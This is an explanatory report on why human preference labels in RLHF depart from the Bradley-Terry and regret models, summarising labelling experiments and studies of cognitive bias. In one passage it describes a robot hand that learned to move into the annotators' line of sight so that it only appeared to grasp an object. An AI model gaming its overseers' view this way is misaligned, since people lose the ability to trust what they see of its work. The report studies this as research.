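# Limits of human judgement that training and influence cannot remove, and what they mean for learning from human feedback

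## What does learning from human feedback assume about the people who give the labels?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it when they can recognise a good result but cannot write a rule that measures one, as with a helpful answer or a simulated robot's backflip. They show people pairs of outputs, record which one each person prefers, and use a learning algorithm to infer from those choices what the people value. That inference requires an assumption about how people's values affect their choices. The usual assumption is a simple formula, which people do not follow exactly, partly because they have limited time, attention and skill. Better instructions, training and interfaces reduce the mismatch, but some of it seems to come from limits that no instruction can remove.

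### From a choice to a trained system

The modern procedure comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two video clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and either picked the better clip, called the two equal, or declared them impossible to compare. Pairs declared impossible to compare were left out of the data. Each recorded judgement is called a preference label, and took three to five seconds on average. A neural network, the reward model, then learned to score behaviour so that the clips people had chosen tended to score higher. Meanwhile, the agent learned by trial and error to maximise this predicted reward, and the contractors compared new clips as its behaviour improved. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback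 was enough for most of the tasks.

With language models, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Developers use these choices to train the reward model, which is typically a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number. They then train the original model to write responses that score well. OpenAI's early InstructGPT system used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 to train the language model against it, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Training now has many more stages. Developers train heavily on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and use preference labels mainly for qualities such as tone or clarity, which have no right answer to check. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip the separate reward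 model and train the language model directly on the labels, but the method keeps the same assumption about how people choose.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The formal account starts from a person who has a reward function: a rule, which nobody can observe, that gives every outcome a number for how good it is. The reward model is an estimate of it. To get from one to the other, the algorithm needs a preference model, a formula for the probability that a person with a given reward function will choose A over B. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo system for rating chess players. Writing r(A) for the reward of A, it reads:

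P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Put another way, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A equals A's reward minus the other option's reward. The probability of choosing A is 0.5 when this difference is 0, 0.73 when it is 1, and 0.88 when it is 2. Adding ten to every reward changes none of the probabilities, because the differences stay the same.

Fitting the reward model means running the formula backwards. For each label the algorithm computes a penalty, the cross-entropy loss:

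loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

The algorithm then adjusts the reward model to make the average penalty small. Suppose the reward model currently scores A higher than B by 2. A label for A carries a penalty of 0.13 and pushes the two scores slightly further apart. A label for B carries a penalty of 2.13 and pulls them together about seven times as strongly. If 88 per cent of labels favour A, these effects cancel and the estimated difference stays at 2. The algorithm thus infers the distance between two outputs from how often people pick the worse one, so the reasons for their errors matter a great deal.

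### The rationality coefficient

Some people choose more reliably than others, and a common extension of the formula adds a number for this. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it as β and multiply the reward difference by it. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability that they pick the better option approaches 1. Researchers call β the rationality coefficient, or use its inverse, the temperature. The plain Bradley-Terry model sets β to 1.

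| Reward difference | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The value 0.88 appears twice in the table because only the product of β and the difference enters the formula. A careful person with a mild preference (β = 2, difference 1) produces the same labels as a less careful person with a stronger one (β = 1, difference 2), and no number of labels is enough to tell them apart. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that nobody can estimate β without some case in which the true rewards are already known. In practice, developers pick a value. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting β too high leads to poor estimates of the rewards when the person makes mistakes, and that setting it too low is safer.

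The formula implies that the chance of a mistake falls towards zero as the difference between two clips becomes extreme, but people still sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the contractor answers at random, which caps the probability of a correct label at 0.95, however obvious the choice.

### What the formula takes for granted

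The Bradley-Terry model places everything a person cares about on one scale and assumes that the scale does not change. This has a testable consequence. If a person picks A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C 73 per cent of the time, each pair is 1 unit apart on the scale. A and C are then 2 units apart, so the person must pick A over C 88 per cent of the time. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies his textbook, traces the single scale to the utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern (1947), which derives it from a few axioms about orderly preferences. He thinks that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF: preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, can be circular when the options are complex, and reduce many qualities to one number.

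In this model, the chance of a wrong label depends only on the difference in reward between the two options. If two four-line poems differ in value as much as two forty-page contracts do, people should mislabel both pairs equally often, which is hard to believe because the contracts are much harder to compare. A more serious problem is that, for any positive β, the model has people choosing the better option more than half the time, so it cannot represent a comparison that most people get wrong. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, cite a famous counterexample from psychology. When told about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student concerned with social justice, most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller, though the second description includes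 every case of the first. If such judgements served as labels, the algorithm would assign the wrong answer a higher reward, and more labels would reinforce the error. Collecting more labels averages out noise, which is variation without a pattern, but not bias, which is error in a consistent direction. Horter and colleagues object that standard practice, with one fixed β for all people and all comparisons, treats every error as noise.

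The formula also has no term for the other options a person has seen or for the wording of the question. Yet *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of experiments in which both affect people's answers. People choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told that it has a 10 per cent mortality rate. They will prefer A to B in a direct choice and then rate B higher. A reward model trained on such answers may learn the effects of how the questions were asked as well as people's values.

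Ghafouri and colleagues accept the model as a reasonable approximation where the criterion is clear, people hold settled views and the interface does not distort them. They expect many comparisons between a plainly good and a plainly bad answer to meet these conditions. How well the model fits is therefore a matter of degree. Conformance is how closely people's labels match what the preference model predicts from their reward function. Choosing a model that describes people better can raise conformance, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, observe that some gap remains because individuals differ and much that affects a choice is hard to model. They instead try to change how people answer.

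### Bounded rationality

Economists had met the same problem much earlier. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, criticized the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his options, has stable preferences and can compute which option ranks highest. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations when a choice is at all complex. He proposed replacing economic man with a chooser whose rationality fits the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have, an approach now called bounded rationality. He wrote that some constraints on choice lie "within the skin of the biological organism", and that a theory should take them as given, as it does the speed at which an animal can run.

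People with limited ability to calculate can still choose sensibly. In Simon's example, a person selling a house sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that meets it, so he doesn't have to rank offers he hasn't yet received. Simon also tried a similar shortcut on two chess positions. Eight moves by each side allow roughly 10^24 lines of play, but by searching only for clearly winning positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100. He also doubted that people value every outcome on a single scale, and allowed for pay-offs with several components that a person can't always trade off against each other.

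Jeon and colleagues connect this tradition to the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some fixed amount on average. The least committal guess about their behaviour is then the formula with a coefficient β, which is smaller when the shortfall is larger. This justifies the formula, but only weakly, because an average shortfall doesn't determine which choices the person loses reward on. An annotator who, like the house seller, accepts any answer that looks complete will reliably separate good answers from bad ones but choose at random between good and excellent ones, and no single β describes both behaviours.

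### Four sources of mismatch

A label can depart from the preference model for four quite different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

People who give labels may apply a different rule from the one the algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues study people who compare routes on a map. A person can judge a route by the rewards collected along it (partial return) or by how far its decisions fell short of the best ones available (regret). If someone judges by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, their labels look wrong even though they made no mistake. When people judge text, the criterion itself can be ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another.

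Annotators may not try to give good labels. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers often pay annotators per example, which rewards cutting corners, and that some workers now use a chatbot to do such tasks.

The people who give the labels may not know enough to judge what they see. Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The annotators saw only flat images, so they could not tell whether the hand had reached the object or was just in front of it. As a result, the hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead of towards the object.

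Finally, the person may lack the capacity to make the judgement, even though they understand the rule, want to get it right and have all the information they need. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

Elicitation interventions, meaning changes to the instructions, training, display or question, act on the first three causes. Clear instructions settle which rule to apply, better pay and attention checks raise effort, and a fuller display supplies knowledge. An interface can also make a comparison less demanding, but it doesn't change the person's capacity. A dataset does not record why a label is wrong, so a bored annotator's error looks the same as an overloaded annotator's. Separating them requires an experiment in which researchers pay more, teach the rule or show the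 missing facts, and then measure the residual gap, the mismatch that remains. Limited capacity does not explain all of that gap. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people sometimes answer without having any preference, for instance when they must rate a routine greeting, and in that case there is no reward function for the label to misrepresent.

### Three meanings of "cannot be removed"

People who say that a limit of this kind cannot be removed may mean any of three things. Deciding which of two large computer programs has fewer security flaws can serve as an example.

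An annotator with only ten minutes and a plain text window will do little better than guess, but more time and better tools would remove this limit.

An expert given a year, good pay and thorough training will find many flaws in a hundred thousand lines of code, but no unaided person can keep all the interactions among those lines in mind. Software that traces the interactions may overcome this limit.

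Some limits hold in principle for every judge, whatever aids they have. Computer scientists have proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever misbehave in a given way. It is also impossible in principle to tell β apart from the size of the rewards when the only evidence is which option people chose.

Casper and colleagues draw a related distinction between tractable and fundamental problems, but theirs concerns the method. They call a problem fundamental if solving it would require a method that is no longer RLHF. They count simple mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, though a footnote concedes that nobody can eliminate them entirely. Any one of these mistakes can be prevented, but some will always occur, and saying only that they "cannot be removed" hides this difference. Also, a person who fails at a task in ten minutes might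 succeed in a year, and one who fails alone might succeed with a good tool. The following sections therefore treat the three meanings separately.

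## How far can training and interface changes move people toward an assumed preference model?

Before researchers can move people towards a preference model, they have to decide what the model assumes people are judging. This is fairly simple when someone compares two answers to one prompt, because everything to be judged is on the page. But someone comparing the behaviour of a robot or a vehicle usually sees two segments, which are short stretches cut from a longer task. They can judge a segment by the rewards in it, the position it leaves the agent in, or the quality of the decisions, and these criteria often favour different segments.

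Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether they could get labellers to follow a rule that the researchers chose. Training and on-screen information moved labels much closer to that rule in most conditions, and rewording the question had a smaller effect. One kind of training had no measurable effect once the labellers switched to a new game.

### Three ways to judge a segment

Partial return is the sum of the rewards collected during a segment. The standard assumption is that people tend to prefer the segment with the higher partial return, and Christiano and colleagues made this assumption for their video clips.

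The other rules need one more quantity. Let V(s) be the value of a position s, meaning the total reward that the best possible play would collect from there until the task ends, averaged over chance events. The change in expected return measures how much better or worse off the agent is after the segment than before it:

change in expected return = partial return + V(end) − V(start)

Regret adds up what each decision gave away:

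regret = sum over all moves of [V(position) − Q(position, move)]

Here Q(position, move) is the expected total reward from making that move and playing perfectly afterwards. A perfect move has a Q equal to V and adds no regret, so a segment of perfect moves has zero regret and any other segment has positive regret. To get a preference model, researchers put one of these statistics into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward. Regret gets a minus sign because lower regret is better.

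A small grid world shows how the rules differ. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for a coin that it can collect once, and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which ends the task. It starts five moves away, so V(start) is 50 − 5 = 45. On route A it drives three moves straight towards the destination. On route B it drives three moves directly away from the destination and picks up the coin.

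| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −2 |
| Value of the end position | 48 | 42 |
| Change in expected return | 0 | −5 |
| Regret | 0 | 5 |

By partial return, B is better by 1, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will choose it 73 per cent of the time. By regret, A is better by 5, and the formula predicts that people will choose it more than 99 per cent of the time. Most people would presumably pick A. Under partial return, the routes differ only by the coin, so an algorithm that assumes partial return lowers its estimate of the coin's value with each label for A. With enough such labels, the estimate will become negative, which would mean that the person dislikes coins.

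In this example the change in expected return equals regret with the sign reversed, as it does whenever moves have predictable results. The two differ when results depend on chance. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, consider an agent that can take a safe option worth 0 or gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. If the prize is 9, the gamble loses 0.5 on average, so taking it is a mistake with a regret of 0.5. When a gamble that happened to win is compared with the safe option, partial return and change in expected return both favour the gamble by 9, while regret favours the safe option by 0.5.

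The same example shows a weakness of partial return. A person who followed it without error would rank winning above playing safe, and playing safe above losing, whether the prize was 9 or 11. The gamble is worth taking at 11 but not at 9, yet the labels are identical, so no number of them would be enough for the algorithm to learn whether to gamble.

### Why regret is harder to compute

A labeller can apply partial return by adding up what they can see in the segment. To apply regret, they also need the value of the position where the segment ends, which depends on the best possible continuation, and the segment doesn't show that. The labeller can work this out on an empty road by counting squares, but on a map with toll surfaces, obstacles and hazards they have to search through routes. The number of routes multiplies with every move, which is one reason planning is hard for people. Knox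 and colleagues designed their test map so that subjects could easily recognise bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most positions. They also note that the regret model assumes people can tell optimal from suboptimal behaviour, which is less plausible for people with less expertise.

The learning algorithm has a version of the same problem. The reward function is not yet known, and each candidate implies different values for every position, so calculating them exactly would mean solving the whole planning problem again after each small adjustment. Knox and colleagues instead prepared a collection of ways to play the game and recorded how many coins, obstacles and so on each would go on to meet from any position. The algorithm can then score these records under any candidate reward function and use the best total as an estimate of V. This was still slower than learning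 with partial return, and the collection has to contain some good ways to play, which may be hard to arrange in a complex task.

### Which rule fits people who have had no training in either

Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to play a delivery game and then asked them to compare segments of it. They recruited 143 people but excluded 58 for poor scores on a comprehension quiz and another 35 for preferring a segment in which the van hit a sheep, the worst outcome in the game. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 labels.

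The researchers scored each preference model by its average cross-entropy loss, which RLHF also uses in training. Guessing 50–50 on every pair gives a loss of 0.69. Partial return had a loss of 0.62 and regret had a lower loss of 0.57, so regret described people's preferences better. Even when the difference in partial return was held fixed, the labels depended on the start and end positions, with correlations of at least 0.3, so people were considering more than the rewards inside the segment.

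However, neither model fits closely. A loss of 0.57 means that the model typically gave the label the person chose a probability of about 0.57, compared with 0.54 for partial return. The fit looks worse than it is because the researchers picked many pairs on which the two rules disagree, and because each answer of "same" gives any model a loss of at least 0.69. Even so, Knox and colleagues expected people to deviate from any simple model, including regret. They suggested that training and interface design might bring people closer to such a model, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later tried this.

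### The delivery-game experiments

In the game, the van moves one square at a time on a grid of streets. Each move loses 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts an extra 1. Reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either event ends the game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught all subjects these rewards and let them drive the van before asking them to compare segments, most of them three moves long. The researchers therefore knew the reward function subjects were supposed to use and could calculate what each rule predicted for every pair, but they gave the learning algorithm only the labels.

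In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group that they tried to push towards a particular rule. They measured conformance by cross-entropy loss, using the overall reward scale that fitted best, and by accuracy. Accuracy is the percentage of labels predicted by a "noiseless" version of the rule, which always picks the segment with the better statistic.

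The most direct intervention showed subjects the statistic while they labelled. For each segment, 39 subjects saw the partial return, 43 saw the regret, and 42 saw neither. The interface called regret the "opportunity cost" and showed it as the gap between the best score possible from the start and the best score still possible after the segment. All three groups answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the numbers. Accuracy rose from 48.6 to 75.3 per cent for partial return and from 55.9 to 75.8 per cent for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offer the intervention as a proof of concept. Developers could not use it in practice, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function they are trying to learn.

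Training is more practical. Ten subjects learned to calculate partial return ("score so far"), and ten learned a form of regret ("biggest possible final score"), which is partial return plus the value of the end position. This form leaves out the value of the start position because both segments in a pair started from the same square. The subjects labelled 18 practice pairs and received feedback on the last twelve. They labelled the first six before hearing the rule, the next six after a worked example, and the last six after a warning against the opposite habit. The partial return group, for instance, learned not to favour a van merely because it looked likely to score well later.

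Each subject then labelled 50 pairs on a new map, without feedback or displayed statistics. Accuracy was 75.5 per cent for partial return, compared with 53.7 per cent in the control group, and 75.4 per cent for regret, compared with 68.8 per cent. But trained subjects had to say which path had the highest "score so far" or the highest "biggest possible final score", while the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", so the results combine the effect of the training with that of a more pointed question.

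A developer would normally want to train people on a toy problem and then have them label a different task. To test whether the training carries over, the researchers trained new groups of ten in the delivery game as before, then taught them a space game with different pictures and rewards and had them label that. Partial return training carried over strongly, with accuracy of 86.3 per cent against 60.0 in the control group. Regret training did not carry over, with accuracy of 72.6 per cent against 72.9.

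The simplest intervention changes only the question. Nine subjects per group, with no training in either rule, answered "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (meant to encourage partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (meant to encourage regret). Asking about immediate outcomes raised accuracy for partial return from 54.8 to 65.2 per cent. Accuracy for regret barely changed when subjects were asked about decision-making (68.7 per cent, compared with 69.9 for the question about preference).

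A final experiment added luck, so that regret and change in expected return would no longer coincide. The map now had tunnels, and a van that entered one came out of another at random, without penalty. Entering a tunnel was a good bet only when the van was far from its destination. One group of ten answered the question about decision-making, and another answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers hoped would draw attention both to the rewards and to where the van ended up. Neither question moved labels significantly towards its own target, and accuracy for regret fell under the question meant to raise it. By the loss measure, the "start with" question shifted labels significantly towards regret, which was not its target. The researchers had chosen the earlier questions by drawing up a list and voting on it. The tunnel result suggests that a team needs to measure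 a question's effect rather than rely on its own reading of the question.

| Intervention | Target rule | Subjects (intervention / control) | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, intervention | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | +26.7 |
| Statistic on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | +19.9 |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | +21.8 |
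| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | +6.6 |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | +26.3 |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | −0.3 |
| Question wording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | +10.4 |
| Question wording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | −1.2 |
| Question wording, with luck | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | +1.6 |
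| Question wording, with luck | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | −4.7 |

On the loss measure, both on-screen statistics, both kinds of training in the same game, and partial return training in the new game had significant effects at p < 0.01. The wording about outcomes was significant at p < 0.05, and the other interventions had no significant effect on their target rule. These tests treat each label as a separate observation, but each group's 450 or 500 labels came from only nine or ten people, and one person's labels tend to be similar. The p-values therefore overstate the evidence that another ten people would respond the same way.

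The accuracies also describe a selected set of people. The researchers discarded data for poor comprehension or inattention from 19 of 49 subjects in the same-game training experiment and 33 of 60 in the question experiment. They recruited replacements until each group was full, except for one question group, where they could not find a tenth person who passed and settled for nine. They lost the discarded data from the on-screen experiment and do not know how many people they excluded. In the same-game experiment, only 1 of 11 subjects failed after regret training, compared with 9 of 19 after partial return training and 9 of 19 in the control group. Regret training may have taught people the game better, in which case the other two groups kept only their stronger members and the comparison understates the training's effect.

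### Is 75 per cent a ceiling?

Four of the ten intervention results lie between 75.3 and 75.8 per cent. This clustering does not prove that people can reach no higher conformance, or that limited attention or skill accounts for the remaining quarter of labels.

But the four results come from tasks of very different difficulty. Subjects who saw each segment's partial return only had to compare two numbers, while subjects with regret training had to estimate the best continuation of each of two routes in their heads. If limited mental capacity determined the scores, the subjects comparing numbers should have done much better, but they did not.

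A more likely explanation for the on-screen results is that people sometimes chose to ignore the numbers, since no one had told them to follow them. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a smaller study on robot learning, found similar behaviour. Its interface displayed each clip's total reward above it, for reference when a pair was hard to judge. In the kind of comparison the paper illustrates, most of the five volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total. The paper's explanation is that a movement can score well and still look clumsy to a person watching it.

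The result of 86.3 per cent in the space game is also hard to reconcile with a general limit near 75 per cent. Subjects had the same partial return training and had only just learned the game. The games themselves may explain the difference. In the delivery game, brick lowers the score by only 1 more than ordinary road, whereas in the space game an asteroid field lowers it by 10 more than open space, so one segment's score will often be clearly higher. If so, accuracy depends heavily on which pairs the researchers show.

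Ties could also have a large effect. Most three-move drives along ordinary road cost exactly 3, so many pairs in the delivery game probably have equal partial returns, and the noiseless rule favours neither segment. Subjects could also answer that they had no preference, which the researchers recorded as half a vote for each segment, or that they couldn't tell, which the researchers dropped. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do not state how they scored either kind of tie when calculating accuracy. If a fifth of the pairs were tied and every tie counted as an error, someone who applied the rule perfectly would score 80 per cent. Such scoring could explain why the control result for partial return was 48.6 per cent, slightly worse than tossing a coin, but so could people following regret on the many pairs where the rules conflict. Until someone recalculates the figures without ties, the 75 per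 cent figure is not a reliable guide to how often people fail to apply a rule.

The failure of regret training to carry over to the space game is better evidence for a limit of capacity. On 7-point scales afterwards, subjects with regret training reported more difficulty focusing than those with partial return training (2.4 against 1.2, where 7 means "very difficult") and rated themselves worse at working out the statistic they had learned (4.6 against 6.0). Both differences were significant at p < 0.05, and neither appeared in the experiment that used only one game. Reluctance doesn't seem to explain the failure, because the regret group agreed with their rule more than the partial return group agreed with theirs (6.6 against 4.8). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that learning two games and a demanding calculation tired people out.

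This is a plausible account of ten people, but it doesn't establish a fixed limit. A score of 2.4 is close to the "very easy" end of the scale. The control group's choices already agreed with the regret model 72.9 per cent of the time, which left less to gain. A break or a second day might also remove the fatigue of a long session. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by quick intuition instead of calculation, since untrained subjects seem to approximate it that way already.

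If there were a real ceiling, conformance would eventually stop rising even as subjects received more training, time and pay. Each group in these experiments received only one amount of one intervention, so the results show how far that amount moved people, but not how much further they could go. Psychologists have come closer to testing for a ceiling in other kinds of judgement, by combining high stakes with repeated teaching.

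### Conformance is not validity

Raising conformance to an assumed preference model is useful only if the labels remain valid, meaning that they still reflect the person's own reward function. If a developer told every labeller to pick the left-hand segment and then assumed a preference model in which people do so, conformance would be perfect, but the labels would contain no information about what anyone wants.

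Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend their interventions to change only how people turn a reward function into a choice, not the reward function itself. A labeller who uses partial return reports which outcome they value more, while one who uses regret reports which decision was better. Both reports can be true at once. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying the ticket was still a mistake. The researchers suggest deliberately collecting both kinds of label, because together they contain more information than either does alone.

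After the same-game training, however, the regret group agreed with their rule more than the partial return group did with theirs. Subjects rated how often they agreed that the better path was always the one their rule favoured, on a scale where 7 means "always agreed". The regret group averaged 6.3 and the partial return group 4.2. Partial return training thus produced labels that fitted the model well but that the labellers only partly agreed with. That is harmless if the algorithm treats the labels only as reports about scores so far. If a developer later reads them as judgements about which behaviour is better, many of them will be wrong in a consistent direction.

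Better conformance did not reliably lead to better learned rewards. The researchers fitted a reward function to each set of labels, found the best behaviour under it, and scored that behaviour with the true rewards. After partial return training in the delivery game, the labels conformed much better than the control group's, but the rewards learned from them led to near-optimal driving less often.

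The cause lies at least partly in the partial return model. Adding the same amount to the reward for every move changes none of the model's predictions about segments of equal length, but it can change the best plan. Adding 2, for example, makes driving earn money, so the best plan is to circle the map forever and never deliver anything. Labels can rule this out only if some pairs include a segment that ends early and so contains fewer moves. Knox and colleagues deliberately collected such pairs, but in the training experiment Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used mostly random segments, which produced too few such pairs. When they added 50 artificial pairs in which one van reached the destination early, learning with partial return improved for every group.

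Conversely, regret training did not raise conformance in the space game, and asking about better decision-making did not raise it significantly in the delivery game, yet in both cases the learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the control group's did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared the curves by eye, without a statistical test, so the improvements may be chance. They may also be real, since a reward function can benefit from a few informative labels that barely change the average across all labels. Either way, a team that measures only conformance won't know whether its intervention improved the learned rewards.

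The researchers gave subjects a reward function and checked whether the labels matched it, so this design also cannot test how an intervention affects judgements based on people's own values. Someone judging a real robot or assistant brings such values, and nobody has a known reward function to check the labels against. In that setting, an intervention that looks harmless when the rewards are dollars in a game could replace the person's judgement with the developer's rule, and conformance would appear to improve in exactly the same way. Most language-model training has so far avoided this choice of rule because labellers compare single responses, for which the segment-based models largely coincide. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the choice to matter more as developers train language models on longer tasks with many steps.

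### What labellers believe about the agent

Regret compares each decision with perfect play, assuming perfect play afterwards. People watching a learning system may expect it to be much less competent. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, so a labeller who prefers it conforms to the regret model. But if the trained car is slightly clumsy, that label makes it more likely to drive off the cliff.

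One proposed preference model keeps the form of regret but replaces the best possible continuation with the one the labeller expects from this agent. A label for the inland road then need not be an error. The labeller may have the reward function that the algorithm assumes and reason correctly from a lower estimate of the agent's skill. Such beliefs could cause some of the mismatch that researchers find when they assume optimal play, and training people to calculate regret would not remove that part.

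Dandekar and colleagues also ask what a labeller ought to believe. They analyse a simplified case with error-free labels on single moves. If the labeller misjudges the value of one move by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ / (1 − γ) in expected return. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the misjudgement.

They then ran simulations in a small grid with cliffs, where the agent moved at random some fraction of the time and a simulated labeller assumed a fraction that could differ from the true one. When the agent never moved at random, the average return was 7.9 if the labeller assumed this correctly and 3.5 if it assumed random moves half the time. When the agent did move at random half the time, the average return was −7.4 if the labeller assumed this correctly and −8.5 if it assumed no random moves. The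 correct assumption usually gave the best results, but when the agent moved at random a tenth of the time, assuming no random moves worked better.

Dandekar and colleagues' experiment with people used videos of a simulated self-driving car. Before labelling, one group watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious. The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed 138, or 46 per group, after applying attention checks and randomly removing some participants to equalise the groups. They kept only answers given with extreme confidence.

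People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. Cliff's delta, a measure of how far two groups overlap, was 0.31. This means that if we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash will be the more cautious of the two 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so it is unclear whether the crash made people more cautious, the safe video made them less cautious, or both. The crash may also have made people think of danger in general. One piece of evidence against this is that people who saw the crash wrote more negative comments about the car's own skills, according to ratings by the language model GPT-4.

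One short video was enough to shift people's preferences, even though everyone compared the same clips. Dandekar and colleagues therefore recommend regularly showing labellers what the current system can do. They distinguish this calibration from manipulation by whether the examples represent the agent's actual behaviour. A developer who showed only the agent's successes could use the same interface to push labels towards riskier driving, and this would not be visible in the dataset.

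## Which faults in judgement survive high stakes, teaching and a second chance?

A person may give a wrong answer because they didn't try hard enough, never learned the method, or didn't notice the error. Psychologists and economists have tested these explanations by raising the pay, teaching people about common errors, and letting them revise their answers. Most of this work uses puzzles with a known answer or choices between lotteries, not preference labels. This lets researchers check an answer against arithmetic or a rule that the person has accepted.

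### Raising the stakes

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether people still make well-known errors when a lot of money depends on the answer. They recruited 1,236 university students in Nairobi, whose median income was about $120 a month. Each student answered two questions without a bonus, then two questions of a different type with a bonus. The researchers randomly set the bonus for a correct answer at $1.30 or $130.

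The questions covered four biases. One was base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common something is. In one problem, people estimate how likely a woman with a positive test is to have breast cancer. They are told that 1 per cent of women have it, and that the test comes back positive for 80 per cent of those who have it and 9.6 per cent of those who don't. Out of 1,000 women, about 8 have cancer and test positive, while about 95 test positive without having it. The answer is therefore 8 in 103, or about 8 per cent, but people usually give a much higher figure.

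The Wason selection task tests whether people look for evidence that could prove a rule wrong. Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown, and the rule is that every card with an even number is green on the other side. Only the 8 and the brown card could prove the rule wrong, but people often turn over the green one. The Cognitive Reflection Test uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. If a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, the tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to shift towards an irrelevant number.

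The researchers also wrote more intuitive versions of two tasks. One gave the medical figures as numbers of women, with a diagram. The other replaced the cards with customers in a bar and asked which ones to check for under-age drinking.

| Task | Correct, no bonus | Correct, $1.30 | Correct, $130 | Upper limit on the gain from $1.30 to $130 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 34% | 38% | 48% | 18 |
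| Base rates, as percentages | 11% | 11% | 8% | 4 |
| Base rates, as counts | 25% | 25% | 33% | 18 |
| Wason task, cards | 12% | 19% | 14% | 3 |
| Wason task, bar | 53% | 59% | 62% | 14 |

The last column gives the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval. Students with the larger bonus spent 39 per cent longer on each question than those with the smaller one, so the money did make them try harder. However, scores improved significantly only on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Anchoring did not weaken. With either bonus, raising the irrelevant number by 10 raised the average estimate by about 5. The researchers had asked 68 economists and students to forecast the results, and the average forecast was that performance would improve by a quarter when the bonus rose from $1.30 to $130.

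The wording of the problem mattered far more than the money. With the smaller bonus, students solved the bar version of the Wason task three times as often as the card version, although both versions have the same logic.

Enke and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps people resist a tempting answer but does not give them the right way of looking at a harder problem. Among students with the same bonus, spending an extra minute on a question was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of success. Alternatively, students may have seen no reason to check their work. Their confidence averaged 6.2 out of 7 on both the Wason task and the Cognitive Reflection Test, and the larger bonus barely changed this. In either case, low motivation can't explain most of the errors, but ignorance still could, because nobody taught these students how to solve the problems.

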